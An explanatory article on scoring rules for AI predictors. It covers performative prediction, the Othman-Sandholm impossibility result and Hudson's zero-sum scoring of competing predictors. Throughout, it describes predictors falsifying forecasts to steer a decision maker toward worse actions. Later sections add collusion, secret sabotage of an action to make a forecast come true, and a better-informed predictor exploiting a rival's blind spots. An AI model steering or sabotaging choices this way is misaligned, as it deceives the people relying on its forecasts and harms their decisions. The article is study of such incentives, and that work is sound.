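# Can a stronger predictor steer the decision maker when two AI advisers compete in a zero-sum contest?

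## How predictors are scored, and why a single predictor may steer the choice

People often decide by asking an expert what each action would lead to and then picking the one with the best forecast. In research on this arrangement, a *predictor* is any adviser, human or AI, that reports probabilities and is rewarded for their accuracy, and the *decision maker* reads the reports and chooses one action. Some actions have outcomes that are easier to predict than others, so a predictor rewarded only for accuracy can gain by steering the decision maker toward those actions. One proposed remedy is to have two AI predictors compete, each earning more the further it outscores the other. It is less clear whether a predictor that knows more than its rival about some actions could profit by distorting its forecasts so that the decision maker picks those actions.

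Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) illustrate the problem with a single predictor using road traffic in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*. Suppose jams on a highway called Route A are hard to predict, while traffic on Route B is easy to predict. A forecaster who falsely announces a terrible jam on Route A sends all the drivers to Route B and gets a good score for an accurate forecast there. The false forecast doesn't lower the score, because nobody drives on Route A to find out whether it was true.

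The same incentive matters for Oracle AI, an AI safety proposal that *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) takes as a starting point. The proposal would restrict highly capable AI systems to making predictions and leave the pursuit of goals to people. That is much less reassuring if the predictions themselves push people towards particular actions.

### Paying for honest probabilities

A forecast here is an *outcome distribution*, a list of the possible outcomes with a probability for each. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026) gives the example of a firm deciding whether to replace its software. The possible outcomes are "exceeds target", "meets target", "minor failure" and "major failure". The expert gives them probabilities of 0.05, 0.65, 0.25 and 0.05 under the old system, and 0.45, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.20 under the new one. The firm values the outcomes at 10, 9,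 5 and 0. A *decision rule* is the procedure that turns such reports into a choice. The firm's rule is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add the results for each system, and choose the system with the higher total. It therefore keeps the old system, which scores 7.60 against 7.45 for the new one.

The firm also needs a way to pay the expert. A *scoring rule* is a formula that sets the payment based on the forecast and the outcome. The obvious rule, a payment equal to the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average, while reporting that rain is certain earns 0.70.

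A *strictly proper scoring rule* removes the temptation because the forecaster's expected score is highest only when it reports its true belief. The two most common are the log score and the Brier score. The *log score* is the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. For the forecaster who believes 0.7, reporting 0.7 scores −0.611 nats on average and reporting 0.9 scores −0.765. The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. With a minus sign in front, so that higher is better, reporting 0.7 scores −0.21 on average and reporting 0.9 scores −0.25.

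Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace these rules to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". Today the forecasting site Metaculus uses the log score and Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, point out that the standard loss for training language models on text is the log score with its sign reversed. Developers can also use such scores to train a model specifically to forecast. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions about news events, comparing five strictly proper scores as rewards. Training on the Brier score cut the average squared error on unseen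 questions from 0.186 to 0.165. The side effects of a scoring rule therefore matter for AI predictors, because training can optimise the score directly.

### Why predictable outcomes score higher

As a side effect, an honest forecaster's average score depends on the event as well as on the forecaster. Under the Brier score, if the true chance is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is −*p*(1−*p*) − (*p*−*f*)². An honest forecast sets *f* = *p*, which makes the second term zero and leaves the first, which depends only on how uncertain the event is.

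| True chance of success | Honest Brier score | Honest log score (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.250 | −0.693 |
| 0.25 | −0.188 | −0.562 |
| 0.10 | −0.090 | −0.325 |
| 0.01 | −0.010 | −0.056 |

Choosing a different proper score does not fix this. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) prove in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that, setting aside some technical conditions, a rule is strictly proper exactly when the honest forecaster's expected score is a strictly convex function of the true distribution. A blend of two different distributions therefore has a lower expected score than the average of their separate expected scores. Under the log score, for example, an honest forecaster averages −0.325 on an event with a 0.1 or 0.9 chance, but −0.693 on an event with a 0.5 chance, which is the even blend of the two. Under any strictly proper rule that treats success and failure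 alike, the honest forecaster's expected score is also lowest at 0.5.

Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations depend on both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the situations were, so a mediocre weather forecaster in a settled season can outscore a good one in a stormy season. A weather forecaster normally does not choose the season, but a predictor that advises on decisions may be able to influence which situations it is scored on.

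### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The usual guarantee of honesty assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the event. Inflation forecasts break this assumption because they change what consumers do, which changes inflation. This is called *performative prediction*, a term that *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, credits to Perdomo and colleagues. It comes from the term "performative utterance" in philosophy, which means a statement that does something by being said, such as a promise.

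Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers see the forecast before deciding whether to withdraw their money. Three forecasts would be accurate if published: a 10% chance of a run, a 60% chance and a 90% chance. Under the log score, the 60% forecast averages −0.673 nats and the other two average −0.325 each. A predictor that compares these three would avoid 60% and be indifferent between the other two, even though a run is unlikely under one and likely under the other.

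A score-maximising predictor may also make forecasts that don't come true. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence outcomes, the forecast with the highest expected score is almost never accurate. The predictor gives up some accuracy to make the world more predictable.

In Hudson's hospital example, the forecast that scores best leads to the higher death rate. An intensive care unit gives extra care to any patient whose forecast chance of death exceeds 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No forecast can be accurate for these patients, because any forecast above 70% triggers the care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves the risk at 90%. The best-scoring report is exactly 70%, the closest the predictor can get to 90% without triggering the care. Under the log score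 it averages −0.441 nats, against about −1.03 for a forecast just above the threshold.

### Conditional predictions

The hospital could do better by asking for *conditional predictions*, each of which is a distribution over outcomes given that a particular action is taken. A truthful predictor would then report a 0.2 chance of death with extra care and a 0.9 chance without it. These reports may still influence which action the doctors take, but they cannot change the chance of death given that action, so an accurate answer exists again.

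Boeken and colleagues work out when this holds in general. The forecast must affect the outcome only through the action on which the prediction is conditioned. If "extra care" covers several treatments, and the forecast influences which one the doctors use, some of the old problem remains.

Conditioning also creates a new problem. The hospital observes only what follows from the option it took, so nobody can check the forecast for the other option. Hudson notes that the predictor's best pair of reports is now a 90% chance of death without extra care and something above 90% with it. The hospital concludes that extra care does no good and withholds it. The patient dies with probability 0.9, as forecast, and the predictor averages −0.325 nats. An honest pair of reports would have led to treatment and a lower average score of −0.500 nats.

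This is *steering*: choosing reports in order to change which action is taken.

### Othman and Sandholm's example

In 2010, Othman and Sandholm introduced the problem of choosing actions from conditional predictions. They gave a cleaner example, which Hudson restates. Two actions can each succeed or fail. One succeeds with probability 0.5 and the other with probability 0.25. The decision maker wants success and follows the *max decision rule*, choosing the action with the best reported distribution. A single predictor knows both probabilities and earns the log score for its prediction about the action taken.

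If the predictor is honest, the decision maker takes the 50% action, and the expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693 nats. Suppose the predictor reports 0.2 for the 50% action and the true 0.25 for the other. The decision maker then takes the 25% action, and the expected score is 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562 nats. The lie gains the predictor 0.131 nats and halves the decision maker's chance of success. Boeken and colleagues calculate that the Brier score also favors the lie, with about −0.19 for lying and −0.25 for honesty.

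The predictor's expected score depends on which forecast it falsifies. It could also try to get the 25% action chosen by overstating that action's chance of success, say as 0.51. But then the decision maker takes that action, the inflated forecast is scored against the real outcome, and the expected score falls to −0.703, slightly worse than under honest forecasts. Understating the better action's chance doesn't lower the predictor's score, because that action isn't taken and the false forecast is never tested. A good track record doesn't protect the decision maker from this, since over a thousand such decisions the chosen action would succeed about 250 times, as the predictor forecast.

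### The impossibility result

Othman and Sandholm proved that, with a single predictor, no symmetric scoring rule is quasi-strictly proper when combined with the max decision rule. The problem in the example is therefore not limited to the two particular scores it used.

For a single predictor, a scoring rule is *quasi-strictly proper* if, whatever the true probabilities are, every report with the highest expected score leads to the best action and describes that action honestly, and the predictor gains nothing by lying about the other actions. It is called "quasi" because it need not reward honesty about actions that aren't taken. Boeken and colleagues show that with one predictor and a decision maker who always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that meets the other requirements can provide that reward.

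*Symmetric* means that relabelling the outcomes or the actions leaves the scores unchanged. For example, under the log score, a predictor that gave a probability of 0.8 to the outcome that occurred receives ln 0.8, or about −0.223, whether that outcome was success or failure.

Symmetry and strict convexity explain the theorem for rules that score only the forecast for the action taken. Symmetry gives an honest predictor the same expected score for an action with a 25% chance of success as for one with a 75% chance. Strict convexity makes that score higher than the expected score for an action with a 50% chance. So when the real options have 50% and 25% chances of success, the predictor expects a higher score if the decision maker takes the worse one. Under the max rule, a single unchecked lie can cause the decision maker to do so.

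By the theorem, each symmetric rule fails for some true probabilities, though not necessarily for all of them. If the two actions had succeeded with chances of 0.5 and 0.75, the better one would also have been the more predictable, and the predictor would have had no reason to lie. The same is true for the firm with the software. It should keep the old system, and under the log score an honest forecast averages −0.926 nats for that system and −1.192 for the new one. But the decision maker consults the predictor because the true probabilities are unknown, so it cannot tell whether the better action is also the more predictable one.

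Dropping symmetry would avoid this problem. The firm put numbers on its four outcomes, so it could pay the expert according to how well things turn out, and the expert would then want the best action taken. Hudson insists on symmetry on the grounds that people often cannot write down what they value across every possible outcome, and that this difficulty is central to AI alignment. With a symmetric score, the decision maker only has to look at the reported distributions and say which is preferable. Choosing partly at random, so that every forecast might be tested, would also avoid the problem, but the decision maker must then be willing to take some bad actions.

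Ordinary training need not teach an AI system to steer. Turtel and colleagues, for example, trained on past events, whose outcomes the model's forecasts could not affect. Hudson lists several ways steering could still arise. A model might search over possible reports and pick the one with the highest expected score, competition between models might favour those whose influence makes them look accurate, or a model trained on historical data might generalise badly once its forecasts do have influence. These are reasons for concern about future systems more than observations of present ones, and the theorem concerns only what maximises the score.

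### Adding a rival

Hudson avoids the impossibility by keeping the symmetric score and adding a second predictor. Each predictor receives its own score minus the other's, which is called *zero-sum scoring*.

With two predictors, the best report for one can depend on what the other reports, so the analysis uses the *Nash equilibrium*, a set of reports from which neither predictor can raise its expected reward by changing only its own report. Suppose two forecasters both know that the chance of rain is 0.7, and each is rewarded by its own Brier score alone. Both reporting 0.7 is an equilibrium, because a forecaster who switched to 0.9 would lower its expected reward by 0.04. If one reports 0.7 and the other 0.9, the second can gain 0.04 by switching to 0.7, so those reports are not an equilibrium.

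The subtraction is meant to keep either predictor from gaining by bringing about a predictable outcome, since a rival with the same knowledge would get the same bonus for it.

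## Why zero-sum scoring works when both predictors know the same things

Call the two predictors A and B, and let *s* be a symmetric, strictly proper score such as the log score or the Brier score. If the decision maker takes an action and some outcome follows, then

payment to A = *s*(A's forecast for that action, outcome) − *s*(B's forecast for that action, outcome).

B's reward is the negative of A's. With more than two predictors, each one's reward is its own score minus the average of its rivals' scores. Forecasts for the other actions don't affect the reward.

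The Brier score makes it easy to see what the subtraction does. Its expected value is −*p*(1−*p*) − (*p*−*f*)², where *p* is the true chance of success and *f* the forecast. The first term is the same for both predictors, so it drops out, and A's expected payment is

(*p* − *f*<sub>B</sub>)² − (*p* − *f*<sub>A</sub>)²,

which is B's squared error minus A's. The log score works the same way with a different measure of error. In Othman and Sandholm's example, getting the decision maker to take the 25% action instead of the 50% action raised an honest forecaster's expected log score by 0.131 nats. With two honest predictors, both scores rise by 0.131 and both payments stay at zero.

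Subtracting B's score from A's also preserves the usual incentive for honesty. Once the action is settled, A's report cannot change B's score, so A faces a strictly proper score minus a constant and does best by reporting its true belief. But if A's report changes which action the decision maker takes, both scores change, and showing that A cannot gain this way requires a further argument.

### From forecasting contests to decisions

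Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, devised this kind of payment for contests in which nobody has a decision to make. Several forecasters predict the same event, and each receives their own score minus the average score of the others. Kilgour and Gerchak suggested using it for bets among several people and for surveys with a fixed budget. The organiser can set the total reward at zero, as Johnstone (2007) notes in *The Parimutuel Kelly Probability Scoring Rule*, so the contest can pay for itself. Chun and Shachter (2012), in *Strictly Proper Mechanisms with Cooperating Players*, include the forecaster being paid in the average, which halves every payment when there are two predictors but doesn't change their incentives.

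The payment needs to depend on the margin, not just on who comes first. A contest that rewards only rank can also be zero-sum, but it can reward dishonest reports. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) considers two forecasters who give an event chances of 0.8 and 0.9, with a single prize for the better score. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which it believes has a chance of 0.2. If the first instead reports a number above 0.9, it wins whenever the event happens, which it believes has a chance of 0.8. People do play contests this way. The winner of a 2017 competition to forecast American college basketball games, run by the data science site Kaggle, described modelling the rivals' likely entries and then searching for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

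Witkowski and colleagues point out that, in a contest with no decision attached, honesty remains optimal if the organiser adds to or subtracts from a forecaster's score anything that depends only on the outcome and the other forecasters' reports. The organiser could, for instance, subtract the score of a fixed 50% forecast. That would not help a decision maker, because the fixed forecast scores −0.693 nats on every action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, a predictor scored relative to it would expect zero from honesty and 0.131 from the lie, so the incentive to lie would be unchanged. Subtracting the score of an equally well-informed rival does help, because that score rises and falls with how predictable the action's outcome is.

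In 2023, Hudson and Johannes Treutlein proposed scoring two AI predictors' conditional predictions this way. Hudson then developed the theory in a December 2024 preprint and a 2025 paper at AAAI, a large AI conference.

### The main theorem

The theorem combines zero-sum scoring with the *optimistic-max rule* (renamed "ISA-max" in the AAAI paper), under which the decision maker judges each action by its most favourable report and chooses the action that looks best. Hudson proves that this combination is quasi-strictly proper if at least two predictors are competing and all of them know the true distribution for every action. In every equilibrium, the decision maker takes the best action and receives an honest forecast of it.

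Two predictors and Othman and Sandholm's two actions are enough to follow the proof. It first shows that both predictors have an expected payment of zero in every equilibrium. A predictor that reports the truth about every action cannot have a lower expected score than its rival, whichever action the decision maker takes, so honesty guarantees an expected payment of at least zero. In an equilibrium, neither predictor can gain by switching reports, so neither expects less than zero. Since the payments sum to zero, neither expects more than zero either. So a set of reports isn't an equilibrium if either predictor could get a positive expected payment by switching to a different report.

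Now suppose B overstates the 25% action's chance of success as 0.60. The decision maker takes that action because 0.60 is better than the other action's 0.50. A can report the true 0.25 without changing the choice, since the decision maker looks only at the more favourable report. A then expects −0.562 nats and B expects −0.815, so A's expected zero-sum score is 0.253. The same argument applies to any report that looks better than the truth about the best action. Such a report must be false, and if it determines the choice, the rival can gain by predicting the chosen action honestly, so no equilibrium contains such a report.

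That leaves making the best action look worse than it is, the lie that worked for a single predictor. Suppose both predictors report 0.20 for the 50% action and 0.25 for the other. The decision maker takes the 25% action, and both predictors earn zero. If A instead reports the true 0.50 for the better action, the decision maker takes that action and B's false forecast is scored. A's expected score is −0.693 nats and B's is −0.916, so A earns 0.223 in expectation. In general, when no report makes any action look better than the best action really is, one honest report on the best action is enough to get it chosen. The honest predictor then outscores, in expectation, a rival who understated it.

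So in equilibrium, neither predictor overstates or understates the best action, and no other action looks better. The decision maker therefore takes the best action, and both forecasts of it are true. At least one equilibrium exists, because a predictor facing a fully honest rival can never expect to score more than zero, and it can score zero by being honest too.

The table gives A's expected payment in nats for three ways of reporting, with the decision maker's action in brackets. The two numbers in each heading are the reported chances of success for the 50% action and the 25% action.

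| | B honest (0.50, 0.25) | B understates the better action (0.20, 0.25) | B overstates the worse action (0.50, 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A honest** | 0 (50%) | +0.223 (50%) | +0.253 (25%) |
| **A understates the better action** | −0.223 (50%) | 0 (25%) | +0.253 (25%) |
| **A overstates the worse action** | −0.253 (25%) | −0.253 (25%) | 0 (25%) |

Among these reports, only mutual honesty is an equilibrium. In every other cell at least one predictor can gain by becoming honest.

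Zero-sum scoring helps the hospital from Hudson's earlier example in the same way. Suppose one predictor gives a patient a 95% chance of death with extra care, when the true chance is 20%. An honest rival's forecast now leads the doctors to provide the care, and the dishonest predictor loses about 1.91 nats in expectation.

### How far predictors can lie about the other actions

Some lies about untaken actions don't lower a predictor's score and can persist in equilibrium. Hudson notes that these lies are limited, because if one predictor's forecast for an untaken action is inaccurate enough, the rival can overstate how good that action is, get the decision maker to take it, and still score better because its own forecast is less wrong.

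To get the 25% action chosen in the two-action example, A would have to report just over 0.50 for it. Suppose B reports 0.05 for that action. If the action is chosen, B's forecast would average −0.787 nats under the log score, while a report of 0.51 would average −0.703. A can therefore gain 0.084 by exaggerating, so B's lie cannot be part of an equilibrium. If B instead reported 0.20, its forecast would average −0.570, and A would gain nothing by exaggerating. B can report anything from about 0.08 to 0.50 for the 25% action without making exaggeration worthwhile for A.

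The limit depends on the scoring rule. Under the log score, B could not report a zero chance of success because its expected loss would be infinite. Under the Brier score, B could report zero with a squared error of 0.0625. That is smaller than the 0.0676 from A's report of 0.51, so A would lose by exposing the lie.

The limit tightens as an action gets closer to being the best. If the second action had a 45% chance of success, the Brier score would allow reports only between 0.40 and 0.50. A very good possible outcome, even an unlikely one, can tighten the limit further, because a rival could make the action look attractive by adding a little probability to that outcome and predicting everything else accurately.

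A decision maker can therefore trust the forecast for the chosen action to be exact and the forecasts for close alternatives to be approximately right. The forecasts for bad actions may be far off, though never in a way that changes the choice, so they may not be accurate enough for someone who wants to learn how bad the rejected actions were.

### Is zero-sum scoring the only way?

Hudson also proves a uniqueness theorem, which excludes other symmetric scoring rules. The 2023 proposal had no such theorem, and its statement differs between the two later versions.

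Hudson's December 2024 preprint goes too far in stating that if a symmetric scoring rule and a decision rule are together quasi-strictly proper, the scoring rule must be the predictor's own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, plus a constant. The preprint's definition of quasi-strictly proper concerns only what happens in equilibrium, so payments elsewhere can change without violating the definition. For example, the payment could be the difference in Brier scores, doubled whenever the two forecasts for the chosen action differ by more than 0.3. Doubling keeps positive payments positive and zero payments zero, so the main proof still works, but the payment is no longer one score minus another plus a constant.

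The altered rule rewards honesty in equilibrium, but outside it, when a rival makes a mistake, the rule can reward a dishonest report. If the true chance is 0.5 and the rival reports 0.7, an honest predictor earns 0.04. If it reports 0.39 instead, it is far enough from the rival to trigger the doubling, and it earns 2 × (0.04 − 0.0121), or about 0.056.

The AAAI paper excludes such rules by requiring that honesty about any given action be strictly the best choice for a predictor, whatever its rivals report. Hudson also requires that the scoring rule can work for any complete and transitive preferences, meaning that the decision maker can rank any two outcome distributions and ranks them consistently. This condition matters because a decision maker who simply liked predictable outcomes could reward predictors for accuracy alone, since they would already want the same actions as the decision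 maker.

Under these conditions, the payment must be the predictor's own score minus the average of its rivals' scores, plus any function of the rivals' reports. The added function cannot depend on the predictor's own report or on which action the decision maker takes, so the predictor cannot manipulate it. The payments are zero-sum when nothing is added, but not when the decision maker adds, for instance, a flat fee for each predictor.

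Paying predictors a fee to take part could matter when they are people, because people can decline and an AI model in training cannot. *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting* (Lambert, Langford and colleagues, 2008) extends Kilgour and Gerchak's rules to forecasters who stake different amounts of money. It also discusses Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem, by which rational traders who start from the same beliefs, and know each other to be rational, should not trade in a zero-sum market. Two experts who know the same things expect to earn zero from the contest, so they would not take part if it required any effort.

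For symmetric scores, Hudson rightly infers from the uniqueness theorem that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in. The theorem doesn't cover payments based on what the decision maker values. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer work out how much a single expert will reveal under such payments. The decision maker in effect gives or sells the expert shares in the project, and the expert then honestly names the best action and its expected value. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that no scheme can also strictly reward honesty about the rest of the outcome distribution, because any such reward would draw the expert towards actions with predictable outcomes.

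An expert with shares in the firm choosing its software would therefore recommend the old system and value it at 7.60, but would have no strict incentive to report that the old system has a 25% chance of a minor failure. If two predictors know the same things, zero-sum scoring gives both a reason to report that figure accurately, and the firm can pay them without assigning numerical values to its outcomes.

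### Where the proof relies on shared knowledge

Hudson assumes that every predictor knows the true distribution for every action, and the proof uses this assumption at each stage.

The argument that every equilibrium pays zero relies twice on the predictors knowing the same things. First, honesty guarantees a predictor an expected payment of at least zero only if it knows the truth about whichever action the decision maker takes. Second, the predictors must calculate their expected payments from the same probabilities. Suppose A believes an action has a 0.7 chance of success, B believes 0.5, and each reports its belief. Under the Brier score, each expects to gain 0.04 from the other. The actual payments still sum to zero but the expected ones do not, so we can no longer conclude that neither predictor expects a profit.

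The argument against overstating an action works only if a rival knows the correct forecast. In the example, A corrected B's 0.60 to 0.25 and scored 0.253 nats. If A had known less and reported 0.01, it would have averaged −1.159 nats and lost to B's lie. The argument against understating the best action works only if a rival recognises that action as the best and can forecast it accurately. Without such a rival, nobody may have a reason to correct the understatement.

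Full cancellation in the payment formula also relies on shared knowledge. Under the Brier score, predictability cancels whatever the predictors know, leaving the difference between their errors. When both know the truth, honest reports have no error on any action, so neither predictor has a reason to prefer one action over another. If that difference varies between actions, the predictors do have such a reason.

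The proof also works if the predictors share the same mistaken beliefs, with those beliefs in place of the true distributions. The decision maker then takes the action that is best according to those beliefs. Zero-sum scoring gives neither predictor a reason to hide what it knows, but it does not correct mistakes they share.

Older work on contests made a related simplification. Witkowski and colleagues observe that Kilgour and Gerchak, and later Lambert and colleagues, defined truthfulness with the other forecasters' reports held constant, and so unrelated to the outcome. This is harmless when all the forecasters know the same things, because a rival's report then adds no information. But when a rival has private information, its reports are evidence about the outcome, and so is the decision they lead to.

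Differences in belief also allow collusion in larger groups. Chun and Shachter prove that when some but not all of the forecasters form a coalition, and its members disagree, they can do better by agreeing on a common false report. Suppose one of three forecasters believes an event has a 0.2 chance of happening and another believes the chance is 0.8. If both report 0.5 instead, their combined Brier score rises by 0.18 whether or not the event happens. After subtracting rivals' scores, the pair gains 0.09 and the third forecaster loses the same amount. Two predictors competing alone can't gain jointly this way, because their payments sum to zero whatever they report.

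### Indifference to the choice

Under the theorem's assumptions, zero-sum scoring makes the predictors indifferent to which action the decision maker takes. It doesn't give them a reason to avoid influencing that choice, because the score penalizes a predictor only for being less accurate than its rival.

Some attempts at steering still lower A's expected score. With an honest rival, A could get the 25% action chosen by forecasting a 0.51 chance of success for it, but A's expected loss would be 0.141 nats. This loss comes from the false forecast. If the decision maker had switched to the 25% action for some unrelated reason, A would have lost nothing and would have had no incentive to prevent the switch.

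Both predictors could understate the 50% action, and each would still expect a payment of zero, the same as if both were honest. This isn't an equilibrium if they care only about accuracy payments, because either could earn 0.223 by deviating. But if both also wanted the decision maker to take the worse action for some other reason, cooperating would not reduce their expected payments. The theorem applies to predictors that maximise their own payment, so training would have to produce such predictors.

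The theorem also assumes that predictors affect the world only through their reports. Suppose A could secretly sabotage the 50% action, and forecast certain failure while B honestly reported 0.50. Under the optimistic-max rule, the decision maker would follow B's report and take the action. A would then make it fail and earn 0.693 nats. Subtracting B's score doesn't remove A's incentive to interfere, because the interference makes A's forecast accurate and B's wrong.

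## How a more accurate predictor regains a reason to steer

When two predictors know different things, the more accurate one may have a larger lead on some actions than on others. Under zero-sum scoring, it then scores higher if the decision maker takes the actions where its lead is largest. Hudson lists unequal information as a problem for future theory, so the calculations below follow from the definitions and don't contradict the theorem.

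From here on, the predictors are "the stronger" and "the weaker", and the letters A and B stand for actions.

### The accuracy advantage

Suppose the stronger predictor knows the true distribution *q* over the outcomes of some action and reports it, while the weaker predictor reports *r*. Under the log score, the stronger expects the sum of *q*(*o*) ln *q*(*o*) over all outcomes *o*, and the weaker can expect the sum of *q*(*o*) ln *r*(*o*). The stronger predictor's *accuracy advantage* on that action is the difference:

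advantage = Σ *q*(*o*) ln [*q*(*o*) / *r*(*o*)].

Statisticians call this sum the Kullback-Leibler divergence from *q* to *r*. It is zero when *r* equals *q* and positive otherwise. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) interprets it in terms of betting. If a bookmaker sets odds from the weaker predictor's report, a gambler who knows the true probabilities can bet to maximize the long-run growth rate of their money. The divergence is then the expected logarithm of the factor by which each bet multiplies the gambler's money. A divergence of 0.693 nats corresponds to doubling the money with each bet.

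Under the Brier score, the advantage is the squared distance between the truth and the weaker predictor's report. With two outcomes this is (*q* − *r*)², where *q* and *r* are now chances of success. With more outcomes, *Proper Calibeating* (2026) sums the squared differences over all outcomes. MacKay halves that sum, which makes it match the two-outcome formula, and the Brier figures below are also halved unless stated otherwise.

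Every strictly proper score has a formula of this kind. Gneiting and Raftery define a score's divergence as the expected score of an honest report minus the expected score of the report made. This divergence is positive whenever the report is wrong, so a fully informed predictor has an advantage wherever its rival errs. If the stronger predictor also errs, its advantage is the weaker predictor's divergence minus its own.

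| True chance of success | Weaker predictor's report | Advantage, Brier | Advantage, log (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.040 | 0.087 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.144 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.160 | 0.511 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.160 | 0.368 |

The first two rows show that a single predictor's preference for the more predictable 10% action disappears when the rival is right about both actions. In the other rows, the stronger predictor prefers whichever action its rival misjudges most. The decision maker's preferences don't appear in the formula, so the action that gives the stronger predictor the largest advantage may be the best or the worst for the decision maker.

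The choice of score can also change which action benefits the stronger predictor most. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. If the weaker predictor reports 0.30 for an action whose true probability is 0.50 and 0.01 for one whose true probability is 0.10, the stronger predictor gains more from the first action under the Brier score. It gains more from the second under the log score, which penalizes errors near 0 and 1 more heavily.

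The stronger predictor has an incentive to steer when its advantage is larger for some actions than for others. Being more accurate overall isn't enough. If the weaker predictor's forecasts are off by 0.1 for every action, the stronger predictor's Brier advantage is 0.01 whatever the decision maker does. It expects to profit from the contest, but it can't expect to increase that profit by changing the decision maker's choice.

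Steering may also reduce the stronger predictor's expected payment. Under the optimistic-max rule, understating an action achieves nothing if the weaker predictor reports the truth about it. The stronger predictor therefore has to overstate the action it wants, and its false forecast is scored against the outcome. Its expected payment is its advantage on that action minus the divergence of its false report. It gains from steering if this payment exceeds its advantage on the action that honest reports would have led to.

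For the Brier score with two outcomes, this gives a simple test. If the weaker predictor's forecast for the best action is accurate, the stronger predictor gains by overstating another action when the overstatement needed to get it chosen is smaller than the weaker predictor's error on that other action.

### A rival with a blind spot, and a rival that knows nothing

Hudson and Treutlein's 2023 proposal included an example of a blind spot. Two predictors forecast how a user would rate different films. One bases its forecasts on many characteristics of the user and the films. The other does much the same for most films, but always forecasts a rating of zero for *Pulp Fiction*. The first predictor benefits whenever the user picks *Pulp Fiction*, because only it can forecast that rating well.

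For example, suppose the only question is whether the user will enjoy the film. The true chance is 0.6 for *Pulp Fiction* and 0.7 for another film. The weaker predictor reports 0 for *Pulp Fiction* and the correct 0.7 for the other. If the stronger predictor is honest, the user watches the other film and both predictors get zero reward. If it reports 0.71 for *Pulp Fiction*, the user watches that instead. Under the Brier score, the false report adds 0.012 to the stronger predictor's expected penalty, but the weaker predictor's error adds 0.36 to its own, so the stronger predictor's expected reward is about 0.348. Under the log score, its expected reward is infinite, because the weaker predictor gave zero probability to an outcome that can happen.

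Hudson also considers the extreme case of a rival that has no information and forecasts every outcome as equally likely, whatever the action. With two outcomes, this rival always forecasts 50% and gets the same score for every action. The stronger predictor's reward is its own score minus that constant, so it has exactly the incentives of a single predictor, including the preference for predictable outcomes.

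A decision maker who knows that the rival's reports contain no information would sensibly ignore them and follow the stronger predictor. This brings back the single-predictor problem, including the impossibility theorem for symmetric scores. If the decision maker instead applied the optimistic-max rule to both sets of reports, they would treat every action as having at least a 50% chance of success, which would block some understatements but also make all the poor actions look alike.

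### An advantage on a detail that doesn't matter

The weaker predictor can be right about everything the decision maker cares about. Suppose action A succeeds with probability 0.6 and action B with probability 0.5, and both predictors know this. The decision maker wants success and uses the optimistic-max rule with the log score.

The outcome also includes a detail that doesn't matter to the decision maker, such as which of two equally good depots handles a delivery. Both predictors can predict the depot with certainty if the decision maker takes action A, but only the stronger one can under action B. The weaker predictor's best forecast for B gives each depot a probability of one half, whether or not the delivery succeeds.

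There are four possible outcomes: success or failure, with the north or the south depot. Say that the north depot would handle the delivery under either action. The honest reports are then:

| Outcome | A, both predictors | B, stronger predictor | B, weaker predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, north | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Success, south | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Failure, north | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
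| Failure, south | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The reports on action A are identical, so the advantage is zero. On action B, the stronger predictor gives each outcome that can happen twice the probability that the weaker one does, so its advantage is ln 2, or 0.693 nats.

If both predictors are honest, the decision maker compares 0.6 with 0.5 and takes action A, and each predictor receives zero. If the stronger predictor instead reports a chance of success just above 0.6 for action B, while still naming the correct depot, the decision maker takes action B. The stronger predictor's expected log score is then 0.5 ln 0.6 + 0.5 ln 0.4 = −0.714, which is 0.020 nats below the −0.693 it would expect from an honest report on the same action. The weaker predictor's score is ln 0.25 = −1.386. The stronger predictor therefore expects to win about 0.673 nats, and the decision maker's chance of success falls from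 0.6 to 0.5.

Mutual honesty is therefore not an equilibrium here, although the weaker predictor has a reason to change its own reports in response, because it expects to lose what the stronger one gains. If the weaker predictor reports honestly, the stronger one wins either way, by about 0.875 nats if action B succeeds and 0.470 nats if it fails.

The Brier score gives the same incentive. The stronger predictor has an advantage of 0.125 on action B, and lying lowers its expected score by 0.010, leaving about 0.115.

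A single predictor would have no reason to lie in this example. Under the Brier score, it would expect −0.24 from action A and −0.25 from action B, so it would prefer the same action as the decision maker. Adding a less informed rival creates the incentive to steer, so a second predictor can make matters worse as well as better.

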